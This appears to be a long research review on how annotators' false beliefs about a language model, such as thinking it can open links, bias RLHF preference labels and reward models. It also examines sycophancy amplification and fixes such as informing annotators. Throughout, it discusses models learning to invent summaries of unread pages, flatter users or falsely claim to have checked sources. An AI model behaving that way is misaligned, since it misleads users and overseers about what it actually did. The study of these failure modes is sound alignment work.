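Strategic voting is the most likely of these effects to persist in paid annotation. Paid annotators generally know that they are training a model, and being told this was enough to change people's choices in the ultimatum game. Annotators can also form a view of the model's faults without watching it learn. After reading 50 long-winded responses in a morning, they may start voting for whichever response is shorter. Since they never see the next version of the model, they can't tell if it has become too terse.

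## What happens when many annotators share a false belief

When one annotator makes a mistake, the other annotators' labels usually outweigh it. They don't if most annotators make the same mistake because they share a false belief, and some false beliefs about language models may be common enough for this to happen. Nearly half of the Americans in the August 2025 survey thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database.

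### Why more labels don't help

In the linked-page example, annotators who believe the model can browse pick the invented summary (A) over the honest admission (B) 95% of the time, and those who know it can't browse do so 5% of the time. If 60% of the annotators hold the false belief, the share of labels that favour the invented summary is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.37, in favour of A. If every annotator had known the truth, the gap would have been 3 in favour of B.

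More labels give a more precise estimate of the 59% but don't change it, so the wrong result becomes more certain. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that the share of m independent labels favouring a response has mean p, the share in the whole population, and variance p(1 − p)/m. With 10 labels, the honest response still wins a majority by luck about 18% of the time. With 100 labels, this falls to about 3%, and with 1,000 it practically never happens.

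Unlike a shared false belief, carelessness can't reverse the preference unless annotators press the wrong button more than half the time. Suppose all the annotators know that the model can't browse, but each presses the wrong button 20% of the time. Response A then gets 23% of the labels, and collecting more labels makes the honest response's win more certain. The mistakes still shrink the gap from 3 to about 1.2.

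A false belief can do damage even when only a minority of annotators hold it. If 40% of the annotators think the model can browse the web, the honest response still wins, but by only 0.37.

Developers often check labels by measuring how much annotators agree, but that doesn't help much here. Two annotators agree on this pair 91% of the time whether nobody holds the false belief or everybody does. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns more generally that systematic errors can bias results even when agreement is high. Adding AI judges may not provide an independent check either. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when to keep checking a label, cites evidence that AI judges often make the same errors, so ten of them may provide much less evidence than ten independent judges would.

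Beliefs may also come in clusters, for instance because one data company trains all its workers in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula from survey research to show what clustering costs:

$$\text{effective number of annotators} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 annotators are in clusters of 200, and the correlation between the labels of people in the same cluster is 0.1, the effective number of annotators is 48. Clustering doesn't change the average error, but it makes the result depend more on which companies the developer hires. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it among RLHF annotators.

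### What training does with a small advantage

An advantage of 0.37 sounds minor, but training can turn it into a habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF that seeks high scores while staying close to the original model. In their formula, the odds of writing A rather than B become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}$$

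Here π_base is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to that model. For a gap of 0.37, the formula gives these shares of invented summaries:

| Strength of training, β | Model that invented 50% before | Model that invented 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 86% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 81% |

With labels from informed annotators, even β = 1 would have cut the 50% to 5%. The table also shows that the result depends on the rate at which the model invented summaries before training. If that rate were zero, training would multiply it and still get zero.

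Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model, by having the language model write N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If the responses differed only in whether they were invented, the size of the invented responses' scoring advantage wouldn't matter. A model that invents 10% of its summaries has an 81% chance of inventing at least one in 16 attempts, and an invented one would then score highest whether its lead was 0.37 or 3. Real responses differ in many other ways, which weakens this effect.

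Stronger training can also favour the more convincing inventions. Suppose a model writes ten kinds of invented summary equally often. Nine of them each win 60% of the labels against the honest response, while the tenth describes the wrong article and wins only 2%. The tenth loses so heavily that the ten inventions score slightly lower on average than the honest response, so very gentle training would make inventions a little rarer. But at β = 1, training nearly eliminates the tenth kind and makes the other nine more common, so a model that invented half its summaries would now invent 57% of them.

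Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on sycophancy. They took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement rarer. The experiment supports the prediction that optimisation amplifies a reward model's preference for agreement, but it can't show whether annotators' beliefs caused that preference.

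Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer the response that repeats it. Something similar could happen with browsing. People who paste in a link and ask for a summary mostly think the model can open it, since otherwise they would paste in the text. So even if only 20% of users believe the model can open links, they may give most of the thumbs-up clicks on responses to these requests.

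### How wrong the developer's picture of people can be

A developer could try to account for false beliefs by modelling what annotators believed was happening, as Lang and Forré propose. No such model will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer and a more hopeful one.

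Someone can behave almost exactly as the developer expects and still lead the developer to infer a badly wrong reward. In a simplified version of an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the developer tries to infer whether they like high or low numbers. The person behaves as expected, except that if they have an extreme liking for low numbers, they also hugely overvalue a tiny range around, say, 0.9. The range is so narrow that this barely changes their behaviour overall. But if their only recorded choice falls inside it, that choice is strong evidence that they like low numbers, and the developer concludes that they like high ones. Hong and colleagues prove that the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest error possible, so the error has no limit if the range of possible rewards has none.

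The proof places the quirk exactly where the data fall, which would be very unlikely in practice. It also requires a continuous range of actions, while a preference label has only two options. Small modelling errors can still matter for labels when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 99.9% of the labels scores 6.9 higher than the alternative, and one that wins 99.99% scores 9.2 higher.

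The hopeful answer is a limit on the average damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward θ̃ and the true one θ*. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the person's real behaviour π* is from the developer's model of it, π̃. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so the developer must cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

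This result requires behaviour to respond to values in an orderly way. Roughly, if caring more about chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, caring about it even more can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but the limit held in their tests. In one, simulated people underestimated how often a robot would slip in the wrong direction. In another, 10 real people played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model of the players came closer to their real behaviour.

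The tests used demonstrations, so they provide little direct evidence about preference labels. In the browsing example, a developer who assumes annotators are informed expects 5% of them to choose the invented summary, but 59% do. The limit on damage grows with this error, so the damage could still be large. Still, the result gives some reason to think that even a rough account of annotators' beliefs is useful.

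A developer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping and paying more.

In simulations on small grids, such mistakes were often harmless, with a median loss of zero for every kind tested. The worst results came when the robot assumed the person had good options that weren't available and left out the bad options the person had turned down. In one example, a simulated person could demonstrate only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route only with better ones the person couldn't demonstrate, so it inferred that the person wanted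 lava. The average loss from this kind of mistake was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot assumed the same sort of extra options but also included all the real ones.

Shared false beliefs about what a model can do are mainly a problem for feedback from ordinary use, because an annotator who compares two responses can see both options. Users who don't know that an assistant can search the web won't ask it to. A developer who assumes they know about this feature may mistakenly conclude that they don't want searches.

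### Reward models that differ from their annotators

Even a developer with a good account of what annotators believed would have to rely on the reward model, which may not reproduce people's preferences accurately. The OpenAssistant reward model, for example, penalised hedges far more than its annotators had. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such differences between reward models and people for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

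Longer answers are often better, so the researchers needed pairs that differed in little besides length. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions is fairer because both had been rewritten. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores from four reward models.

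| Feature | People preferred the exaggerated version | Reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

Across all five features, the reward models' choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated feature, while the average for people's choices was −0.12. But the reward models chose the version with more lists about as often as people did, and the flattering version slightly less often. General-purpose models acting as judges, however, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

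The jargon result suggests how reasonable labels can train a reward model to favor something people don't. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when the responses differed in little else. Jargon probably tended to appear in better answers in the training data, so the reward models learned to score jargon itself higher. Length had about the same relation to people's choices in the training labels as in the rewritten pairs, so the reward models' preference for long answers probably has some other source.

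Annotators who believe the model can open links could cause a similar mix-up. They would reward phrases such as "the article argues" in invented summaries, and a reward model might then favour those phrases in answers to people who never sent a link. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of the biases by training on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is marked as worse. This lowered the average rate at which reward models disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the developer has to know which feature to look for.

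Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data in which some of the chosen and rejected responses had been randomly swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 16% for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, but accuracy remained fairly high. With half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of many responses did no better than picking one at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

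Those swaps were independent errors. A shared false belief would be even harder to spot, because developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels from the same collection. If 59% of those labels also favour the invented summary, a reward model that favours it will pass the test.

Wu also found that errors do more harm on close pairs. When he swapped the 30% of labels where the reward model's preference was weakest, the model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% where its preference was strongest. A belief can more easily change an annotator's choice when two responses are close, so beliefs may have most of their effect on the pairs where errors do the most harm.

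### Labels with no preference behind them

An annotator may give an odd label because they have no opinion, not because they hold a false belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data contain many such answers, as opinion surveys do. They also describe preferences that people make up on the spot from whatever stands out, and answers that come from misunderstanding the task.

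Some of the researchers' evidence comes from PRISM, where they found 44 cases of a person rating the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot. These cases already looked inconsistent, so they don't show how common such answers are in the whole dataset.

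In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 points to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases.

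This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may have partly selected people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

Repeating a question can help separate missing preferences from false beliefs. Someone with no preference will often answer differently the second time, but someone who is sure the model can browse will usually pick the invented summary again. A consistency filter would therefore keep the annotators with the firmest false beliefs. If it mostly removed people who weren't sure whether the model could browse, it could raise the share of labels that favour invented summaries.

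The format of the question can also affect annotators' answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate responses one at a time and also choose between the same responses in pairs. The two methods produced the same verdict only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Two different students using the same method agreed about as often. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement between methods came from the format, because the students never repeated a task in the same format to show how often they change their minds anyway.

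Stress is a more speculative explanation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work under strain, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They describe how a trained model could learn this preference, but they have no data showing that it does. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job.

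If the hypothesis is right, stress would push many labels in the same direction, as a shared false belief does, so collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias. In one illustration, stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. That moves an even split to 53% in favor of the comforting response, a gap of 0.12 in log-odds. Unlike the effect of a belief about browsing, the effect of stress should grow as annotators see more distressing prompts, and telling them what the model can do shouldn't change it.

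### An experiment that would isolate a belief

Asking annotators why they chose a response wouldn't settle which of these causes was responsible. Wu had 50 people compare responses and explain their choices, but for some pairs he presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised the response they had rejected. Since people can evidently justify choices they never made, their explanations are weak evidence of why they chose a response.

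An experiment with random assignment would be more reliable. For browsing, it could work like this.

1. Researchers collect responses from a model that has no web access. Some pairs set an invented summary of a linked page against an honest admission. Others have nothing to do with links and serve as a comparison.
2. They divide annotators at random into two groups. One group learns that the model couldn't open web pages. The other learns an equally true but irrelevant fact, such as how many languages the model can write.
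3. Both groups label the same pairs, with the same instructions and pay, and in random order. Each annotator sees a few pairs twice, which shows how stable their choices are.
4. Afterwards, everyone answers questions about whether the model could open pages, and about how capable and trustworthy it seemed. These questions come last because they would give away the purpose of the study.
5. The researchers train several reward models on each group's labels, use them to train copies of the same language model, and count how often each copy invents a summary.

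If the groups differ on the link pairs but not on the others, the information about browsing caused the difference. Stress, the question format and a lack of preferences should affect both groups about equally. The final questions show whether the belief changed and whether the information also lowered people's general opinion of the model. The last step matters because training might remove or increase a difference in labels.

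Annotators who are told that the model can't browse might still take this as a hint to rate summaries lower. To check for this, the researchers could add pairs in which the user pasted the full text of the page. An annotator who has learned only that the model can't browse has no reason to object to an accurate summary of pasted text. It would be neater to have the same people label under both beliefs, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did with their two formats, but people can't easily unlearn a fact.

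The experiment could be fairly cheap if the effect is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 59% to 54%, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent labels in each group. If each annotator labelled 20 pairs and labels from the same annotator had a correlation of 0.1, adjusting for clustering would raise this to about 4,600 labels, or 230 people, per group. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study covered only the first half of this design, and no published study seems to have followed a belief about a language model from the annotator to the trained system.

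### When a belief effect is a mistake

Even with a clear result, whether the developer should correct the labels depends on why they asked people for them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. In this role, a label is wrong whenever the designers wouldn't have given it. If the designers know that the model can't browse, they can overrule a label that assumes it can. A true belief can also produce an error if the annotator knows something about the model that the designers don't.

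Annotators may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. An annotator who wrongly thinks the model looked up the dose is then a worse witness. Coyne points to the kind of reasoning that Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, applied to juries. If each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, a bigger jury is more reliable. In the browsing example, each annotator has a 41% chance of choosing the honest response, so adding annotators makes the majority less likely to choose it.

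Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as which words it finds offensive. A belief that the whole community shares is then part of what the developer wants to measure. If 60% of users think the model can browse, labels from similar people will predict quite well which summary users would click on, but not which one they would want if they knew a summary was invented. The developer has to decide which of these it wants to know.

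In the third role, annotators have some authority to decide. Coyne thinks a representative group could have this authority on politically controversial questions, where reasonable people disagree and the public has a claim to be heard. If the developer then discounts some votes because it dislikes the beliefs behind them, it takes back that authority. It can still give everyone the relevant facts before they vote, as a court does with a jury.

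Coyne recommends separating the questions that annotators answer and choosing the annotators' role in each. A representative group has no special authority over whether a model opened a web page, which the developer can check, but it may have some authority over whether a machine should say it is sorry. A member might vote against the apology because they believe that models feel nothing. Nobody can currently prove or disprove that belief, so the developer cannot correct the member with an established fact and has good reason to count the vote as it stands.

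## Whether informing annotators corrects the labels

If annotators give bad labels because they wrongly think a model can browse the web, the easiest remedy is to tell them it can't, though they may forget this, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or go on choosing as before. No published study seems to have measured whether informing people about a language model makes their preference labels more accurate. Researchers have changed people's choices between driving clips and between routes in a simple game, but most of the other evidence is about trust.

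### Stating the model's limits

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about known limits before they start. These could be gaps in the training data, restrictions that aren't obvious (for example, that a car can't turn sharply), or tasks that the trained system will probably do badly. They warn that annotators may need some technical knowledge to understand this information.

Their driving experiment supports only part of the recommendation. After the videos, participants described the car's abilities in writing, and GPT-4 rated the descriptions lower if the participants had seen the car crash. So the videos probably changed both what people thought of the car and what they chose. But the researchers never trained a car on the labels, so they couldn't check whether the labels had become more accurate. A crash video would presumably have made people just as cautious even if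 the car normally drove very well.

The effect of informing annotators also depends on how specific the information is. In the linked-page example, let p be an annotator's estimate of the chance that the model can browse. With the same values as before, the invented summary seems worth 5p − 3 and the honest admission −p, a difference of 6p − 3. The estimates of p below are invented.

| What the annotator has read | Estimate that the model can browse | Chance of picking the invented summary |
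|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 94% |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 80% | 86% |
| "This model can't open links" | 5% | 6% |

The general warning makes this annotator more doubtful, but doesn't tell them which response to doubt.

An experiment on health advice found a similar gap between trusting a model less and knowing when to trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or for health, with or without an explanation of their causes. Everyone then clicked through the same five ready-made chats, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

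The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so about two thirds of the disclaimer group trusted the models more than the average card reader did. The health-specific cards lowered it further. Overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model, though card readers who already knew more about AI were more confident than similarly knowledgeable people who saw only the disclaimer. The cards reduced trust more among people who knew less about AI, but didn't raise their confidence.

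If annotators react the same way, many will trust both responses less but still prefer the one they would have preferred anyway. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of judgement, since someone can feel sure about when to rely on a model and still be wrong.

Specific information can have side effects too. When Kelly and colleagues showed people the real scores of a weak AI system, participants lowered their expectations on all four trivia topics, including mathematics and video games, where on average they already underestimated it. An annotator who learns that a model can't open links might similarly start to doubt its arithmetic.

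### Showing what the model does now

Dandekar and colleagues also suggest collecting labels in rounds, training the system between rounds, and showing annotators examples of its latest behaviour before each one. This would keep the information current and show annotators how their labels had changed the system, which paid annotators normally never find out.

A few examples can easily give the wrong impression. Suppose a car crashes on 1 drive in 20, and each annotator watches three drives picked at random. About 86% of the annotators will see no crash, and the rest will see crashes on at least a third of their drives. Telling them the crash rate would avoid this, although a percentage may not affect people as strongly as a video.

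Current behaviour can also be a poor guide to behaviour after training. In the example of the safe and risky paths, suppose the agent now wins 40% of the time on the risky path but would win 90% by the end of training. Annotators who have watched it lose will choose the safe path. If the agent then stops taking the risky path, later rounds will contain no examples of its improvement, so annotators will have no evidence to correct their belief. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, annotators with an accurate belief sometimes produced a worse agent than optimistic ones did.

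Even plenty of evidence may not fully correct people's beliefs. Kelly and colleagues' participants learned the real scores after every set of questions. They changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, participants judging the stronger AI systems still rated them about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than other participants rated equally accurate people.

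Annotators who see a model's answers without learning which are right may not adjust at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from language models of varying helpfulness. Without feedback on the truth, their reliance didn't significantly follow the models' real abilities. Feedback showed some participants that a model had argued for a false answer four times in a row, but the model still persuaded those who had been unsure of their own answers 61% of the time. Its success rate fell to 21%, close to chance, only among people who had received this feedback and were very confident in their own answers.

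A developer who shows annotators sample responses should mark the errors in them, because a fluent sample with unmarked errors might even raise annotators' opinion of the model.

### Teaching people how to choose

A developer can also teach annotators a rule for choosing. The formula used to fit the rewards assumes that people choose in a certain way, and the developer could influence annotators to choose that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

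Participants learned a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, gains a point for each coin and loses points as it moves. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to get some participants to follow the return rule, which favours the route that has earned more points so far. They tried to get others to follow the regret rule, which in this game favours the route from which the van could still reach the higher final score.

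In the first experiment, the screen showed either the points so far or the regret beside each route, but the researchers didn't tell people to use these numbers. In the second, people learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs. The researchers repeated this with a second game, about a spaceship, so that people learned the rule in one game and applied it in the other. In the third experiment, only the question changed. People saw either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

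The table gives the share of labels that matched each rule, first for people who received no such help and then for those who did.

| Method | People per group | Return rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

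Showing annotators the numbers worked well for both rules, but it isn't practical. To calculate them, the developer must already know the true reward, which the developer is collecting labels to learn.

Training worked better for the return rule than for the regret rule, and the regret training had no effect in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired, since those who learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out regret. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed the regret rule 73% of the time.

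Rewording the question had a modest effect for the return rule and none for the regret rule. When the researchers added tunnels that led to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved labels towards the rule it was meant to encourage. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved labels towards a different rule.

The smaller effects are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Those tests compare individual labels, but in the training experiment only 10 people in each group produced about 500 labels. If labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. By that rough calculation, chance is still an unlikely explanation for the rise from 53.7% to 75.5%, but it could easily explain the rise from 68.8% to 75.4%, or the effect of the reworded question. (The groups judged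 matching pairs of routes, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this.)

Labels that follow the assumed rule don't always train a better agent. In most cases, rewards fitted to the influenced labels led to near-perfect play more often. But the people trained on the return rule in the original game followed it well, and their labels still produced comparatively poor rewards.

### Revealing preferences or replacing them

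Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values. The training experiment went further, because it also changed the question that the trained groups answered. Those who had learned the return rule had to say which path had "the highest score so far". That question has a correct answer, which someone can give even if they think the other path is better.

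Many participants apparently thought so. The researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

| Rule and game | Change in labels that matched the rule | Average agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Return, same game | +22 points | 4.2 |
| Return, new game | +26 points | 4.8 |
| Regret, same game | +7 points | 6.3 |
| Regret, new game | No change | 6.6 |

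Training changed people's labels most when they agreed least with the rule. Four small groups can't establish a general pattern, but we would expect this if the large changes came from replacing people's judgement, since training would have little to change when the rule already matched what they thought.

Replacing annotators' judgement can be legitimate. Designers who use annotators to extend the designers' own judgement, one of the roles Coyne describes, may want everyone to apply the same rule. But they shouldn't present the resulting labels as people's preferences.

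The regret rule also assumes something about the agent's ability, because it scores each step as if perfect play will follow. In the example of the two paths, an annotator trained on this rule must assume perfect play and choose the risky step, even if they correctly suspect that the agent will win only 40% of the time. Their labels would fit the developer's formula better but would steer the agent onto a path where it loses 2 points on average.

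A developer could reword the question to give annotators a fact about the language model without telling them which response to choose. For example, the question could be, "This model can't open links. Which response do you prefer?" Annotators could still choose an invented summary of a linked page if they preferred it. If the developer instead instructed them to prefer whichever response admits the limit, the labels would not show how much annotators value honesty.

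Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different rules. In the case of a lottery, labels based on return can show that winning is better than losing, and labels based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A developer could similarly ask annotators which summary would be more useful if both were accurate, and separately which one they think is accurate. Answers to the second question would reveal false beliefs that the developer couldn't detect from a single choice.

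### What general knowledge of AI changes

Developers could instead teach annotators about AI in general, or hire people who already understand it. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more open to using it. The studies included a comparison of 27 countries and a test of students' willingness to use AI for their assignments. Most people assume the opposite, as did all 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues surveyed.

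They attribute this to awe, because people who don't know how a chatbot produces a sympathetic message are more likely to find it magical. The relationship reversed for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities, with people who knew more being more eager to use AI. People who knew more also generally thought AI was more capable, even though they were less eager to use it.

Knowledge of AI is related to enthusiasm for it, but an annotator's general enthusiasm for AI should favor both responses equally when they come from the same model. Awe might still affect the choice if one response seems more magical than the other, for example if one is a moving account of grief and the other a list of practical advice. Tully and colleagues didn't test this. They also measured what people knew instead of teaching them, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

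*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group learned about language models by playing the part of one in training, while a control group had a different lesson. The first group then scored higher on a literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4). Its trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. Both lessons discussed AI's limitations, which may have made people warier whether or not they had learned more about how the models work.

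*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that literacy makes people's trust more accurate without necessarily raising it. According to the review, people with moderate knowledge judge AI best, novices tend to reject it, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. The claim about novices is hard to reconcile with Tully and colleagues' results. The studies may disagree because some measure knowledge and others measure familiarity, which can differ a lot. In PRISM, for example, familiarity didn't explain people's preferences about human-like tone.

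General knowledge of language models also leaves out particular facts that annotators need. An annotator may understand how a language model predicts the next word but not know whether the annotation tool gives it web access. A short note about the task might therefore correct more labels than a course on AI.

If developers teach annotators about the model, they should probably show them where it fails. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which explanations of where and why an AI might go wrong helped people decide when to rely on it more than general explanations of its reasoning did. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites other studies in which explanations had no effect or made people rely on AI too much.

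### Better comments and better records

An annotation tool can help people say more than "A is better". Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface called FeedbackGPT, which lets users highlight and comment on passages, compare versions side by side and request an explanation of how the model interpreted their feedback. A separate panel shows model-generated questions to help users turn a vague complaint into a specific request. Twenty people each completed one writing task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

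| Measure of users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The difference in clarity wasn't significant. People still wrote things like "Need one more version". They also found the new interface more demanding and didn't rate the finished text or their own productivity significantly higher. Paid annotators with a quota might skip the extra features unless the developer paid them for the time.

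The researchers measured written feedback, not preference labels. Detailed feedback can also rest on a false belief. For example, an annotator who wrongly believes the model read an article might highlight "the article argues" and comment "good, it read the source". The developer would at least see this mistake in the comment, but not in a choice between two responses. Sharma and colleagues suggest using highlights and comments as training data, and developers could also search them for such misconceptions.

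The explanation button is riskier, because the model writes the explanation. A model that invented a summary of a web page may also invent an account of how it read the page. For questions about what the model did, annotators need a record made by the software, such as a list of the pages the model opened. With that list beside the response, annotators don't have to remember a general rule about web access, and they can catch a model that has access but didn't use it. A model can still misreport what is on a page it opened, and the list won't show that.

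Written guidelines could cover the rest. The published rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow nearly do this, but they mostly describe what the chatbot may claim. A guideline for correcting annotators' beliefs would state whether the model in the annotation tool can search the web, run code or remember earlier sessions, and whether the model released to users can do the same.

The last point matters when the annotation tool has no memory but the finished product does. If the guideline states only that the model has no memory, annotators will rightly mark down an invented "as you told me last week". But they may also come to dislike such reminders in general, and training could then make the product less likely to use its real memory. The developer could avoid this by including some pairs in which the earlier conversation is visible and the reminder is accurate.

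Guidelines also leave room for interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators applied the same broad principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, quite differently. A statement that the model can't open links is much less ambiguous than an instruction to reward honesty.

### Experts, checking tools and AI judges

Beliefs about a model matter less when the annotator can tell whether its answer is right. In the earlier example of plain and hedged answers, the annotator's choice depended on their estimate of the model's chance of being correct. Given the same values, an expert who knows the answer is correct picks the plain version 62% of the time, and one who knows it is wrong picks it 12% of the time, regardless of how capable they think the model is.

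This fits the experiment on misleading assistants, in which people resisted bad advice best when they were already confident in their own answers and knew the model's record. But confidence isn't the same as expertise, and a confident annotator who is wrong would resist good advice too.

Expert annotators cost more, and they usually know more about the subject than about the model. A doctor can tell that a dose is correct, but not whether the model looked it up or generated it without checking a source. If the response includes the sentence "I checked the current guidelines", the doctor may believe it as readily as anyone else would.

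Fact-checking tools give ordinary annotators some of the same advantage, provided they have enough time to use them. If the tool is itself a language model, annotators also need an accurate idea of how reliable it is.

AI judges are cheap and can read a complete record of what the model did. A developer can put the facts about web access into every request, so the judge always has them, but it may still give them too little weight. AI judges also have biases. In Haverals and Martin's study, labels naming the author swayed AI judges more than human ones. A judge trained on human preference labels could also have learned the mistakes that the developer wants to avoid.

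Developers can test an AI judge for belief effects more directly than they can test a person, as long as the judge keeps no memory between requests. A developer could give the judge the same pair of responses many times, say in half of the requests that the model that wrote them had web access and in the rest that it didn't, and count how often the judge's choice changed. This would measure how much the stated fact affects that judge's label on each pair. The developer would still have to run the experiment on people to learn how much the same fact affects them.
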